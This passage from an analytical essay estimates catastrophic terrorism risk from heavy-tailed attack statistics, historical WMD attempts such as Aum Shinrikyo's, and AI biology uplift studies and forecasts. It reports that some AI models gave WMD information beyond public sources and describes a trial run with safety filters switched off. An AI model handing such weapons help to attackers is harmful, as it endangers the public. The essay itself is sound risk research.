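They apply the same reasoning to the claim that war has declined since 1945. Without the scaling, wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, with very irregular gaps. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one, so the long peace is unsurprising. Steven Pinker, who won the bet with Rees, is the best-known defender of the view that violence has declined, and one of the people they argue against. They say the data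 favour neither side, and their argument doesn't show that he is wrong. Pinker could also support his view with evidence other than the length of the peace.

The shadow mean has its own weakness because it depends on wars that have never happened. It assumes that one curve describes everything from a regional rebellion to the death of most of humanity. Changing the assumed world population from 7.2 to 9 billion barely alters the result, but that change moves only the curve's upper limit and doesn't test whether the curve changes shape below it.

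Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found that deaths in major epidemics were extremely heavy-tailed. Álvaro Corral (2020) directly challenged the assumption of a power law in his reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*. He reanalysed their 72 epidemics and showed that a log-normal, which has a finite average, fitted them well. It fitted significantly better than the power law over the full range, and the power law did about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. The power law's fitted exponent also rose as he raised the threshold, as it would if the data were log-normal but not if they followed a true power law.

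Corral is right that the data do not establish an infinite average, but even under his curve, recorded averages can mislead. With the values he fitted, the median epidemic on the list kills about 70,000 people, while the average is about 25 million deaths. That average, about 350 times the median, depends on a handful of disasters, so a record that happened to lack them would understate the danger.

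JASON disagreed with Taleb, who had popularized "black swan" as a term for an extreme event that nobody could have foreseen and gave September 11 as an example. JASON argued that an attack of that size looks impossible only to someone who assumes a bell curve, and that a power law allows for it. Statisticians of terrorism are more optimistic than Taleb on this point because they think small attacks do contain information about large ones. JASON still agreed with his practical advice not to rely too heavily on models of the past and to spend something on protection against events those models leave out.

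### Bombs, germs and nuclear weapons

Small attacks provide information about large attacks of the same kind, and nearly all of the data concern bombs and guns. Clauset and colleagues had only 19 chemical or biological attacks, 0.2% of the total. Their curve for those attacks, which counted injuries as well as deaths, had a tail exponent of 0.5, heavy enough to make the average infinite. But much of the tail's heaviness was due to one event, the Tokyo subway attack, which the database lists with 5,012 casualties. Clauset and colleagues considered this figure too high, and almost all of the people it counts survived.

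Clauset and Woodard later estimated a 2.3% chance that a chemical or biological attack would have killed 2,749 people in the 40 years to 2007, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. Their estimate for explosives was 37%. The chemical and biological estimate was lower because those attacks had been rare at every size. It works out to about 0.06% a year, far below the rates implied by Lugar's survey, though his experts had a lower death toll in mind. Clauset and Woodard urged strong caution about using any of their figures for particular weapons as forecasts.

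Whether the curve extends to other weapons depends on what produces it, which nobody knows. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two possible explanations. In one, terrorists plan attacks of all sizes, but governments stop more of the ambitious plots, and the balance between the two produces a power law. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law, and larger cells carry out deadlier attacks. Neither gives much reason to expect attacks with pathogens to follow the same curve as attacks with truck bombs.

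The number of people a bomb kills depends on its size and on how many people are nearby. A contagious disease keeps killing people far from the original attack, so its death toll should look more like that of a natural epidemic. Corral's power-law fit to the larger epidemics had an exponent of 0.34, which means an outbreak ten times as deadly is only about twice as rare, whereas a terrorist attack ten times as deadly is 25 times as rare. The fit describes how deadly epidemics become once they begin. It doesn't measure how often terrorists could start one, which they have never done so far.

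Nuclear weapons pose the opposite problem, because there are no small cases to extrapolate from. An attempt either fails, probably killing very few people, or destroys part of a city. For biological weapons, JASON suggested linking small events to large ones by collecting data on hoaxes, purchases of restricted materials, failed attempts and small attacks, and checking whether they rise and fall together. Analysts could do the same for thefts of nuclear material, but they would still have no data on the last step, from a theft to an explosion.

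A fitted curve can also be too pessimistic if it ignores physical limits. In the example with an exponent of 1.1, 40% of all expected deaths come from attacks that kill more than 100,000 people. A terrorist group could hardly kill that many with bombs and guns. If such attacks are impossible, the share of expected deaths from attacks larger than the typical maximum of 7,400 falls from about half to a fifth. With an exponent of 1.4, the same limit only cuts the share from 13% to 10%. So the frightening results for very heavy tails depend largely on attacks that are too large for conventional weapons and would require a contagious agent or a nuclear weapon.

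### Expected harm and stated probability

Heavy tails make a quiet record weak evidence about expected deaths, but not weak evidence against a forecast of 51%. People who defend old warnings often confuse these two claims.

Expected deaths per year are the annual rate of attacks multiplied by the average number of deaths in each. A period without attacks is evidence only about the rate. If the rate were 0.1% a year and each attack killed half a million people, as in Allison's Manhattan example, 25 quiet years would be 98% probable. Yet the expected toll would be 500 deaths a year, equivalent to ten Orlando nightclub shootings. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from those quiet years that the danger was negligible.

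A forecast of a 51% chance of an attack within ten years implies a 49% chance of a quiet decade, whether the attack would kill 3,000 people or three million. Tail events are hard to see in a short record because they are rare, but a forecaster who thinks an attack is more likely than not within ten years doesn't think it is rare. A few decades are therefore a reasonable test of that forecast, and the absence of an attack counts against it by the modest factor already calculated.

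Taleb, known for publicising heavy tails, draws much the same distinction. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013), written with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, separates yes-or-no predictions, which it describes as largely immune to black swans, from exposures whose size varies. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) adds that the gap between the two grows under power laws, so a good record on yes-or-no questions may be a poor guide to how well someone handles real losses. This counts against sceptics who treat their winning bets as proof that the danger was small, but it doesn't vindicate the people who lost those bets.

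The power law also gives probabilities far below 51% for the attacks that Allison feared. Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario gives about a 6% annual chance of an attack that kills at least 2,749 people. On the same curve, an attack that kills at least half a million is about 1,500 times rarer, with a chance of roughly 0.04% per decade. Nuclear attacks may not follow that curve, so this is not an estimate of nuclear terrorism. But a 51% estimate needs support from evidence about nuclear material, terrorist groups and their plans, because the heavy tail alone gives a probability more than 1,000 times lower.

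A large possible harm also doesn't excuse carelessness about the probability. If a bomb would kill half a million people, raising the chance of an attack over a decade from 1% to 20% raises expected deaths from 5,000 to 100,000. Allison played down the difference between those two probabilities.

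## When the danger itself changes: what past silence still tells us

The arithmetic of quiet years assumes that the danger stays the same from one year to the next. If technology makes attacks easier, the old rate may be a poor guide to the new one. It helps to split the rate into three parts:

rate = N × a × s

The expected number of catastrophic attacks per year is N × a × s, where N is the number of people with enough skill to make a serious attempt, a is the share of them who try in a given year, and s is the share of attempts that end in a catastrophic attack. A period without a catastrophe constrains only this product. By the rule of three, 25 years without one put the product below 0.12 with 95% confidence, but they don't show whether it is low because few people have the skill, few of them try, or most attempts fail.

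Even N is uncertain. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* collected specialists' estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus. One specialist started with academic biologists, removed those who lacked the training or equipment, and estimated 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Another, Michael Montague, started from a pool of 400,000 to 700,000. If N is ten times larger than assumed, a × s must be ten times smaller to give the same rate.

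Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a similar breakdown, multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of the harm. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the rate of attempts and the chance of success, but warn that they are judging only the direction of the change, not its size. The size matters most here, and it depends on why past decades went by without a catastrophic attack.

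### Few try, or those who try fail

Suppose 20,000 people have the skill. If one in a million of them tries each year and half of the attempts succeed, we should expect one success per century on average. We should expect the same if one in 100,000 tries each year and 5% of the attempts succeed. These numbers are invented, but they show that very different conditions can produce the same decades without a successful attack.

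| | Few try | Those who try fail |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | One every 50 years | One every 5 years |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 5% |
| Annual rate of catastrophic attacks | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of 25 quiet years | 78% | 78% |
| Failed attempts expected in 25 years | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Annual rate if technology doubles the chance of success | 2% | 2% |
| Annual rate if every attempt has a 50% chance | 1% | 10% |

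Another century without a catastrophe is equally likely under both columns, so it would not help us choose between them. But if technology gave every attempt a 50% chance of success, the risk of a catastrophe over the next ten years would be about 10% under the first column and 63% under the second.

A small improvement in the chance that an attempt succeeds would not distinguish the two worlds, because doubling that chance doubles the rate of successful attacks in both. After that, the rate in the first world could not rise further, because every attempt would already succeed, while the rate in the second could still rise to 20% a year.

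Both explanations have supporters. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and argues that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism" because "they're busy".

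### Failed programmes as evidence

Failed attempts can separate the two explanations because one predicts many more of them than the other. With the invented numbers, the likelihood ratio for seeing k failures and no catastrophe in 25 years is:

19^k × e^(−4.5)

With no failures on record, the evidence favours "few try" over "those who try fail" by 90 to 1, and with one failure it still does by about 5 to 1. With two failures, it favours "those who try fail" by 4 to 1, and with three, by 76 to 1. The absence of a catastrophe had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, favouring neither explanation, so a couple of failed programmes can be far more informative about which is right than decades without a catastrophe.

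The difficulty is deciding what counts as a serious attempt. Aum Shinrikyo certainly made one, although its programme predates the 25 years. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, notes that the cult's Seiichi Endo had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. (Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader, who was Shoko Asahara.)

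Al-Qaeda also tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed from its programme, and claimed to have material for a nuclear bomb. Bergen, in his CTC Sentinel article, thinks the group had probably bought radioactive waste. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons without developing a serious operational capability, according to Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin in CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026).

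The Islamic State had a chemical programme, territory and, by Bergen's count, 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world. But it used its weapons mainly on battlefields, where chlorine and weak mustard agent were never likely to kill thousands. Whether the record suggests that few groups try or that those who try fail depends on what counts as an attempt. If only attempts at a catastrophe count, there may have been one since 2001, or none, which favours the first explanation. Including every sustained effort to build such weapons adds al-Qaeda, its Iraqi branch and the Islamic State, and strongly favours the second. Any count will also be too low, because some failures never become public.

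I would not put much weight on either ratio, but the attempts do show that some people with money and followers have wanted these weapons, which rules out the most comforting version of "few try".

They also bear on the narrower question of what the failures had in common. Suppose a 5% chance of success is a 10% chance of getting the science right multiplied by a 50% chance of managing everything else, such as buying materials, keeping the secret and carrying out the attack. Perfect scientific advice would then raise the chance of success tenfold, to 50%. If the two figures were swapped, the same advice would only double it, to 10%.

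Aum's history supports both readings. Its scientists failed with germs, which suggests a lack of knowledge. They got much further with sarin, but Manheim told Transformer that they never worked out where and how to release it, and they fell back on a much less effective method than planned. Better advice might have helped with the release too.

In Iraq, the American military killed or captured many of the people behind the chlorine bombs, which stopped in the middle of 2007. The attacks were also working badly. An abandoned programme like this shows that a group wanted the weapon, but not whether it stopped because of its losses or its poor results. Advice from an AI model would not have prevented the losses.

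States have failed as well. A review on the Eukaryote Writes Blog describes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological weapons programmes and Aum's. All produced little of military use for their enormous cost. She blames poor organisation, the loss of know-how that existed only in people's heads, and secrecy, which forced managers to trust results they could not check. These programmes had thousands of times the resources of a lone attacker, so their failures suggest that lack of information was not the only obstacle.

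But a lone attacker has no managers to deceive and no colleagues to inform on them. Kempkey and colleagues point out that AI offers something like a human adviser's guidance while letting the attacker work alone. If organisations failed because of problems within the organisation, their record is weaker evidence about individuals whom AI can advise. It still suggests that anyone who needs a large laboratory would struggle.

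Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether knowledge is really the barrier. Cyberattacks are much easier to study because there are many successes and failures to compare.

### Why terrorists keep to guns and bombs

Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists choose tools that are cheap, easy to obtain and reliable. While politicians worried about WMD and cyberattacks, terrorists were finding new uses for knives and vehicles. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, though President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". Terrorists adopt new communication technology early, as they did with newspapers, television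 and livestreaming, but they are more conservative about weapons.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A new weapon that fails wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it attracts police attention. Most groups also have supporters they don't want to infect. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, not to produce a wave of sophisticated attacks.

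Both articles support "few try", but the reason they give, that biological weapons are unreliable and difficult, would disappear if the weapons became reliable and easy. The share who try, a, depends partly on the chance of success, s, so technology that raises s may also raise a. The rate in the first column of the table could then go well above 2% a year. Once success became likely, attempts would stay rare only if terrorists lacked the desire to make them.

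Counting attacks is also little help in estimating the risk of the largest ones. Even if guns and bombs account for 80% of attacks, a catastrophic biological attack could still come from the other 20%. CSIS accepts this and names as exceptions cults such as Aum and people whom the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. How terrorist groups usually behave is weak evidence about such people.

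So far, terrorists' use of AI fits the conservative account. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, September 2025) found that they had adopted generative AI relatively slowly, despite three years of government warnings. Adoption has since gone further. Bergen reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Bergen also reports that Islamic State members had trained the group in person. None of these uses of AI involved WMD.

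In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ryan Brobst expects the pattern to continue and wants AI companies to guard against conventional attacks as carefully as against WMD. He also observes that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons terrorist attacks fail. This supports the second column of the table and applies to every kind of weapon.

Bergen accepts the history that the conservatives rely on, but thinks new technology is lowering the barriers that explain it. His examples include 16 new viruses that a Stanford University AI program designed. They were harmless to people, and some could kill disease-causing bacteria. He also cites a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information about WMD beyond what was publicly available.

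He considers this warning more credible than the old ones because it comes from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. I find this the weakest part of his case. Several of the old warnings also came from technical experts, including the bomb designer Richard Garwin. Industry leaders know their products but have no special knowledge of terrorists, and their warnings that these products are dangerously powerful also serve as advertising.

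Earlier predictions that biology was about to become easy are also a reason for caution. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that amateur biologists would give terrorists the tools they needed. It quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and a 2008 article that imagined a world in which practically anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. More than a decade after 2014, no one has caused a catastrophe with an organism made this way. However, those forecasts were about tools, and a person with tools still needs to know what to do when an experiment goes wrong. AI models can help with that, which gives Bergen a reason to think this time is different.

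### Can words replace experience?

People who doubt that AI will help much usually argue that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this assumption. They examine the Norwegian extremist who, without formal training, made his own explosives for an attack in 2011, and argue that written guidance can convey most of what such a project requires. Three AI models from 2024 also gave them accurate instructions for a difficult virology task. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

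The Norwegian case supports their argument less than it seems to. They chose it because the attacker succeeded, and a fair test would also count the people who tried to follow instructions and gave up. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo, but he killed 69 more on the island of Utøya, almost all of them with guns. People with accurate instructions can also fail to make a finished product, and laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices have given less alarming results than written tests.

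Using Brent and McKelvey's argument to explain the past raises a deeper problem. If words were always enough, textbooks and published papers should have been enough before AI, at least for people with some training. The long absence of catastrophic attacks would then have to be due to a lack of people who wanted to try, and better instructions would change little. They can reply that the words used to be scattered across thousands of papers and that a paper cannot answer questions. That reply is reasonable, but it means that AI adds patient, interactive help, which is closer to the help from an experienced colleague that believers in tacit knowledge had in mind.

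### Amodei's missing overlap

Amodei's explanation combines the two columns. He suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and patience. AI could give the second person the abilities of the first. *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits a similar idea to the AI safety analyst Holden Karnofsky, who described two populations with little or no overlap.

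In terms of the formula, a is not one number. It could be very low among biologists and much higher among the people to whom AI would give a biologist's skills. Suppose AI adds 180,000 people to the original 20,000. If the newcomers are as reluctant as the biologists, the rate of attempts rises tenfold. If they are ten times as willing, it rises 91-fold:

(20,000 × 1 + 180,000 × 10) / 20,000 = 91

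*Who Should We Fear More* describes a model in which less powerful actors can quickly become the likelier source of an attack as the number of necessary steps falls. To illustrate with my own figures, suppose a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step and a weak one has a 30% chance. With ten steps, the strong actor is 3^10, or about 59,000, times as likely to finish. Even if weak actors are 1,000 times as numerous and equally willing, a successful attacker will almost certainly be strong. With two steps, the strong actor is only nine times as likely to finish, so a successful attacker will almost certainly be weak. If attacks come to require fewer steps, a history in which the few capable attackers resembled Ivins and Aum would be a poor guide to who comes next.

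Bergen's evidence on education seems to contradict Amodei. In 2006 Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 terrorists behind five major attacks. Every mastermind had a university degree, and more than half of the group had attended university, most of them to study scientific or technical subjects. In a later book, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among terrorists who had been to university.

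Amodei answers that if an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed will have high ability, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated. This is a good reply to the 2006 study, which covered only successful attacks. But terrorist movements have long included technically educated people who were prepared to kill, and Aum even had a trained virologist, Endo. Amodei accepts that such people exist but says they are rare, and an engineer with an AI adviser is closer to being one than an engineer was in 2001.

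Biology graduates provide a better test. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Swiss life scientists similarly observed in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) that the tools had been available for years and that they knew of only one large case of misuse.

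This record is good evidence that trained biologists almost never use their training to kill, whether because they don't want to or because they fail. If degrees had been awarded at the present pace for 25 years, graduates would by now have held them for a total of about 3.1 million person-years. No graduate from that period is publicly known to have carried out a deadly biological attack. By the rule of three, the rate of such attacks among them is below about one per million person-years.

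The lack of catastrophic attacks by biology graduates isn't good evidence against Amodei, because he predicts that trained biologists will be reluctant to attack. It would count against him only if the graduates resembled the people AI will newly equip, and he argues that they don't. It does refute the cruder claim that spreading biological skill to any group produces attacks in proportion to the number of people who gain it.

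Amodei himself raises a better objection, that people who want to kill may not choose germs even when they can. An attacker might catch the disease, cannot easily pick the victims and has to persist for months, and biological weapons do not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the defence analyst Al Mauroni asks why a disturbed person would not just buy a rifle and go to a shopping mall, and challenges those who worry about AI-assisted bioterrorism to name one terrorist group that wants to do it. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help someone grow and store an organism, but argues that it could not help them obtain the right strain or spread it effectively.

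Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown that they can be very patient. He also notes that types of mass murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common in the following decades, and no change in technology explains the shift. If killers copy one another, a could stay near zero for years and then jump after a single well-publicised attack. But the same observation should make him less confident that such a jump will happen, because biological attacks may never catch on.

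He does not expect an attack as soon as it becomes widely possible, and says he would bet against one. He claims the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years, so his forecast is hard to test early. But it does cover both ability and motive, which many of the older warnings did not.

### What 25 quiet years are worth

If technology multiplies the annual rate by m, then T quiet years under the old conditions provide as much evidence about the new rate as T/m quiet years under the new conditions. This is because a new rate of r corresponds to an old rate of r/m, so the probability of T quiet years under the old conditions is e^(−rT/m). The table applies this to the invented numbers, starting from 1% a year in every row.

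| Why the past was quiet | What technology changes | New rate per year | What 25 quiet years are worth now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few try | Every attempt succeeds | 2% | 12.5 years |
| Few try | Ten times as many people have the skill and are equally willing | 10% | 2.5 years |
| Few try, because skilled people rarely want to | 180,000 newcomers are ten times as willing | 91% | About 3 months |
| Those who try fail, mainly for lack of knowledge | Success rises from 5% to 50% | 10% | 2.5 years |
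| Those who try fail, mainly for other reasons | Success rises from 5% to 10% | 2% | 12.5 years |

The 91% is a yearly rate rather than a probability, and it assumes that newcomers succeed half the time. At that rate, the chance of three quiet years is only 7%, so a world in which AI had fully equipped a large and willing population would not stay quiet for long. The quiet years since chatbots became widely used are some evidence that we are not yet in that world, but we can't tell from them whether safeguards, remaining technical obstacles or a lack of interest has kept us out of it. At 10% a year, the chance of three quiet years is 74%, so they are very weak evidence against the less extreme possibilities.

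When technology changes, evidence about people's motives remains more useful than evidence about their failures. If even people with the means and a wish to kill had consistently ignored biological weapons, that would still be reassuring once the weapons became easier to make. Aum's failure with anthrax is much less reassuring, because it shows that a determined group in the 1990s lacked something that a similar group might now be able to get. For the loners who worry Amodei, the most useful records are probably police files on mass shooters, which would show how many had looked into poisons or germs and given up because it was too hard, and how many had never been interested.

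## How AI test results become risk estimates

AI companies and outside researchers try to measure directly how much AI models would help terrorists, because the historical record only shows how rarely terrorists caused a catastrophe with earlier tools.

A capability evaluation tests an AI model on its own. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work either with an AI model or with the internet alone, then compare the two groups' success rates. The uplift is the difference between those rates, or their ratio.

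AI can make novices several times as accurate and still leave most of their answers wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the scores as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, which means novices with AI still got about five answers in six wrong.

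Neither kind of result is a probability of attack. In the formula N × a × s, a test can help estimate how many people have the skill (N) and how often their attempts succeed (s), but it gives no evidence about the share who try (a). The volunteers in a laboratory trial don't want to hurt anyone, and the organisers give them a laboratory and materials. A terrorist would have to obtain both without attracting police attention, and then choose a pathogen that spreads. Turning a test score into a risk estimate requires an estimate for each of these steps.

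### Six parameters

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, converts AI test results into a risk estimate for one scenario, in which one to five people make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so it is closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI than to a total.

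The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, such as buying materials and avoiding detection. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of people the epidemic would kill. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. Where AI changes a figure, the table gives the value before and after.

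| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: could manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
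| Product: annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The bottom row adds up to 0.16% a year without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti also ran 100,000 simulations using ranges instead of single values, and got central estimates of 0.15% and about 1.0%. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of the range without AI is higher than the central estimate with AI.

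The higher figure is conditional on AI models passing two tests and nobody adding safeguards. Models pass the first if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. They pass the second if a panel of security experts gives attack plans written with AI help an average score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier exercise, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

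The three-month limit makes the first test demanding. Righetti estimates that only a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of work would continue for three months, and that 8% would continue for a year. In the forecasts he draws on, people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the successes expected from science graduates without AI. An AI model that helped only these people would add little risk, because there are few of them.

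Biologists with doctorates account for three-quarters of the risk in the "before" figures, while science graduates account for 60% in the "after" figures. This shift illustrates Amodei's worry about giving a biologist's skills to people who are not biologists.

Righetti also assumes that people outside the first group would be twice as willing to try once AI made success more likely. If their willingness stayed the same, the total would rise to 0.69% instead of 1.14%. So nearly half the increase comes from an assumption about motives, which capability evaluations can't test.

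Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase that Righetti values at about $100 billion. These figures are medians of the simulations. Multiplying his central estimates of an epidemic's probability and death toll (2.5 million) gives about 3,800 and 26,000 deaths a year. The medians are lower because a few simulated epidemics are enormous, which barely affects a median. If AI also helped to identify a virus as dangerous as the one that causes Covid-19, the chance of an epidemic would rise only to 1.3% a year, but the median toll would reach 52,000.

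### Where history enters

Righetti needs data from the quiet decades to estimate R in his model of future AI. He looked for past attackers with a science degree who might have chosen a contagious weapon if they could have made one, and settled on about two in 30 years. He converts this to 0.01 attempts per million people per year.

Two cases are a weak basis for estimating a rate. Even if both clearly qualified and nobody had missed any others, the 90% interval for the expected number of cases would run from 0.36 to 6.3, an 18-fold range from chance alone. Having to judge what those attackers would have done adds more uncertainty.

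Righetti therefore also considered other rare kinds of violence. Public sources list about 32 attempts by Americans to assassinate a US president, or roughly 0.1 per million people per year. He thinks attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer, but that public records miss many of them, and he assumes these two errors roughly cancel. The 0.03 he adopts for science graduates lies between the two estimates. Secrecy could make a large difference, since public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year form the intention to use it.

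If the chosen attempt rates apply equally to people who would fail, the model implies about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in 30 years, of which well under 1% would end in the release of a working virus. Public records show far fewer than 80 attempts to build a contagious weapon. Either the attempt rates are too high or nearly all of the attempts went unnoticed, which is possible if most people gave up after a month or two. Intelligence agencies may know which explanation is right.

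The absence of an epidemic is much less informative. At 0.15% a year, the chance of 25 years without one is 96%, so the record neither contradicts Righetti's starting estimate nor gives it much support.

### What the experts said

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed Righetti's draft and entered their own numbers. Their median estimates were similar to his or somewhat lower. The median annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with AI, and median expected deaths were 2,000, rising to 8,000. That increase of 6,000 deaths is half the increase Righetti estimated. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap another's. The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the agreement between their medians and his figures is weaker support than it looks.

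In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters, who had not seen Righetti's estimates. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Both figures are higher than Righetti's even though they are for a death toll ten times larger, but the survey's question was not limited to lone attackers.

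The two studies are not independent either. Righetti used the survey's answers as one of his sources, and the institute recommended his superforecasters. Citing them as separate confirmations repeats the mistake people made with Allison's book and Lugar's survey.

Most respondents thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a 1.5% risk in 2028. Yet the same institute put a similar question to 77 people later in 2025, and the median was 0.3% again. The two panels may have differed in their general level of worry, and the later one may have expected better safeguards. People also often find a hypothetical capability more alarming than one that has arrived without a disaster. Or the first panel may have treated the test as a sign of much broader abilities, and passing it turned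 out to mean less than they had imagined.

In the survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

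### The Active Site trial

The later panel of 77 had to predict the result of a laboratory trial before publication. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

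The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks modelled on reconstructing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may still have helped. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, about 17% of people with AI would succeed, almost 11 percentage points more than without it. That would meet a 10-point threshold like Righetti's, although his test requires a complete project and Active Site split the work into separate, simplified tasks.

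Other measures were slightly more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI progressed further and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But those who used the models more did no better than those who used them less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

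The forecasters had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 17 virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but the sample is small. Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test but overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory.

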